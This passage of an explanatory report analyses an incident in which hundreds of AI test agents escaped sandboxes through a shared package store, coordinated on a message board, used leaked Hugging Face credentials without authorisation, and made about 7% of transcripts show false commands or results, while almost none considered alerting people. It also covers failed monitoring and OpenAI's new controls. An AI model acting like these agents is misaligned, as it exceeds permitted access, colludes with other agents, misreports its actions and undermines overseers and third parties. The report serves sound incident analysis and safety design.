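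Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check these classifications carefully. Much of their analysis came from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They also found that the model tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they state that it removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions except where they noted it.

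The scale of the cooperation is better established, because the investigators had a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, and could match almost any message to the agent that wrote it. The finding about motives is also plausible, since many of the agents already knew how to produce their flags and thought their tasks were impossible. But the 60% is a rough estimate. If it is broadly right, keeping the answers off the internet wouldn't have removed the main reason for the attack.

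The agents' written reasoning is clearer evidence of whether they knew they were exceeding their task. The transcripts showed agents acknowledging that Hugging Face was out of scope, and one reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Fortune (2026) had suggested earlier, in July, that the agents might not have considered their actions cheating. A search of the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did. Some saw no way to alert anyone, and no one had given them a way.

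### Three assumptions that failed

OpenAI had assumed that containers without direct internet access couldn't reach the internet. That is true only if every service a container can contact is also cut off from the internet. The package store had wider access than the agents, so once the agents could make it send requests for them, the restrictions on their containers no longer kept them off the internet.

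The assumption that the agents were isolated from one another failed more simply, because agents in separate containers can still communicate if some can leave things in a shared place and others can read them. The first message board, in May, required no security flaw, because the agents used access they needed for installing packages. Ending a run also didn't remove what it had left behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys from the earlier attack in the store and used them to regain administrator access.

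Shared discoveries also linked the risks of separate runs. A single agent found the Hugging Face credentials, and hundreds could use them.

The third assumption was that OpenAI would notice a serious problem in time to stop it. After the restart, more than 11 days passed between the first outside access and the alert of 19 July, and that alert concerned a different attack. The monitoring tool had raised an alert on 27 June, but people decided to let the test continue.

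Agents also interfered with the records that investigators rely on. Wijk and colleagues found 96 transcripts, about 7%, in which the agent had made it look as if it had run a different command or received a different result. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests, but they might have missed subtler ones. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. The two findings may refer to different logs, but neither report reconciles them. A safer design would record each command outside any system the agent can alter.

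### Internet access by mistake and on purpose

The agents in July got online by exploiting flaws. In other tests, testers leave a connection open by mistake, and an agent can reach real systems without having to break out. Anthropic, Meta and Google have all disclosed incidents in misconfigured tests. The Decoder, citing METR, also reports that Anthropic's agents had escaped sandboxes to cheat on tasks, and that METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies.

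Developers also give agents internet access on purpose, and agents can misuse it. In one of OpenAI's training runs in May, agents were allowed to use the web through a controlled service. They found credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public and, without authorisation, used them to create a repository and set up a program there that relayed the agents' requests to other sites. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July breach.

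Designers can find access left open by mistake by testing the boundary before the run, for example by checking from inside the container whether anything outside responds. This check would probably have missed the route the agents used in July, because they had to discover a new flaw before they could use it. When access is deliberate, the designer has to limit what the agent can do with it. For example, an agent that only needs to read documentation can be limited to a service that returns saved pages and blocks logins and file uploads.

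The UK AI Security Institute found 19 unsanctioned actions in its own cyber tests, all in 10 of the 122 runs (about 8%). If the actions had been spread at random, about 18 runs would have contained at least one. The sample is small, but it suggests that a run with one unsanctioned action is more likely to have another, which is a reason to stop a run at the first one.

The institute's rate can't be compared with the 700 agents in the OpenAI case, because OpenAI's agents had a shared message board, many impossible tasks and unusually large budgets. Wijk and colleagues also mostly studied agents that had already found the board. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI described incidents involving the institute and the security company Irregular as separate from the breach.

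### Pauses and new requirements

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym completely on 20 July and soon removed the package store from the research environment. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work with the research model's family, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model and others derived from it. But on 29 July it found another version still running. A company can't stop every copy of a model quickly unless it knows where they all are, and OpenAI is now building a tool to find and halt tests across the company.

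Its new requirements address each of the failed assumptions:

| Assumption | New requirement |
|---|---|
| Agents can't reach the internet | High-risk code runs in virtual machines, with separate network controls on the sandbox and on the surrounding cluster. Indirect routes count as internet access |
| Agents can't reach one another | OpenAI isolates, restricts or replaces shared services, and treats unauthorised communication between agents as a reason to alert staff |
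| Staff will notice in time | Models monitor agents' reasoning and actions. Staff must pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false |

The 30-minute rule may be the most important change, because it would have applied to the alert of 27 June. Staff had already confirmed that the activity was real, so the rule would have required them to pause the test. OpenAI also claims that its present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This claim is less impressive because OpenAI revised and greatly expanded the monitoring after learning what the agents had done. A better test would be whether the monitoring catches behaviour that its designers haven't seen.

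In preliminary experiments, the harness and standing instructions that OpenAI normally uses in its products reduced agents' tendency to break into systems outside their task more than a hundredfold. But if one agent in 20 would attack an outside system without these safeguards and one in 2,000 would with them, a test with 20,000 agents would still produce about ten attackers. The experiments also can't show how well the instructions would work if hundreds of other agents were encouraging the attack.

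No outside group has confirmed that the new controls work. Wijk and colleagues' agreement with OpenAI excluded the planned repairs, the effectiveness of existing safeguards and the extent of the security breach. The Decoder reported that, shortly before the agreement, METR had called for AI companies to log such incidents and have independent researchers either investigate the most serious ones or review the companies' findings.

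In September 2026, OpenAI paused training again and proposed that a *safety case* should come before further training runs. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. A safety case for the 7 July restart would have had to explain why the agents couldn't communicate through the rebuilt package store. The staff who handled the June alert knew about the earlier message board and could have raised it. But if only the leaders who approved the restart had written the safety case, they might have left out the message board, because they didn't yet understand what the agents had been doing.
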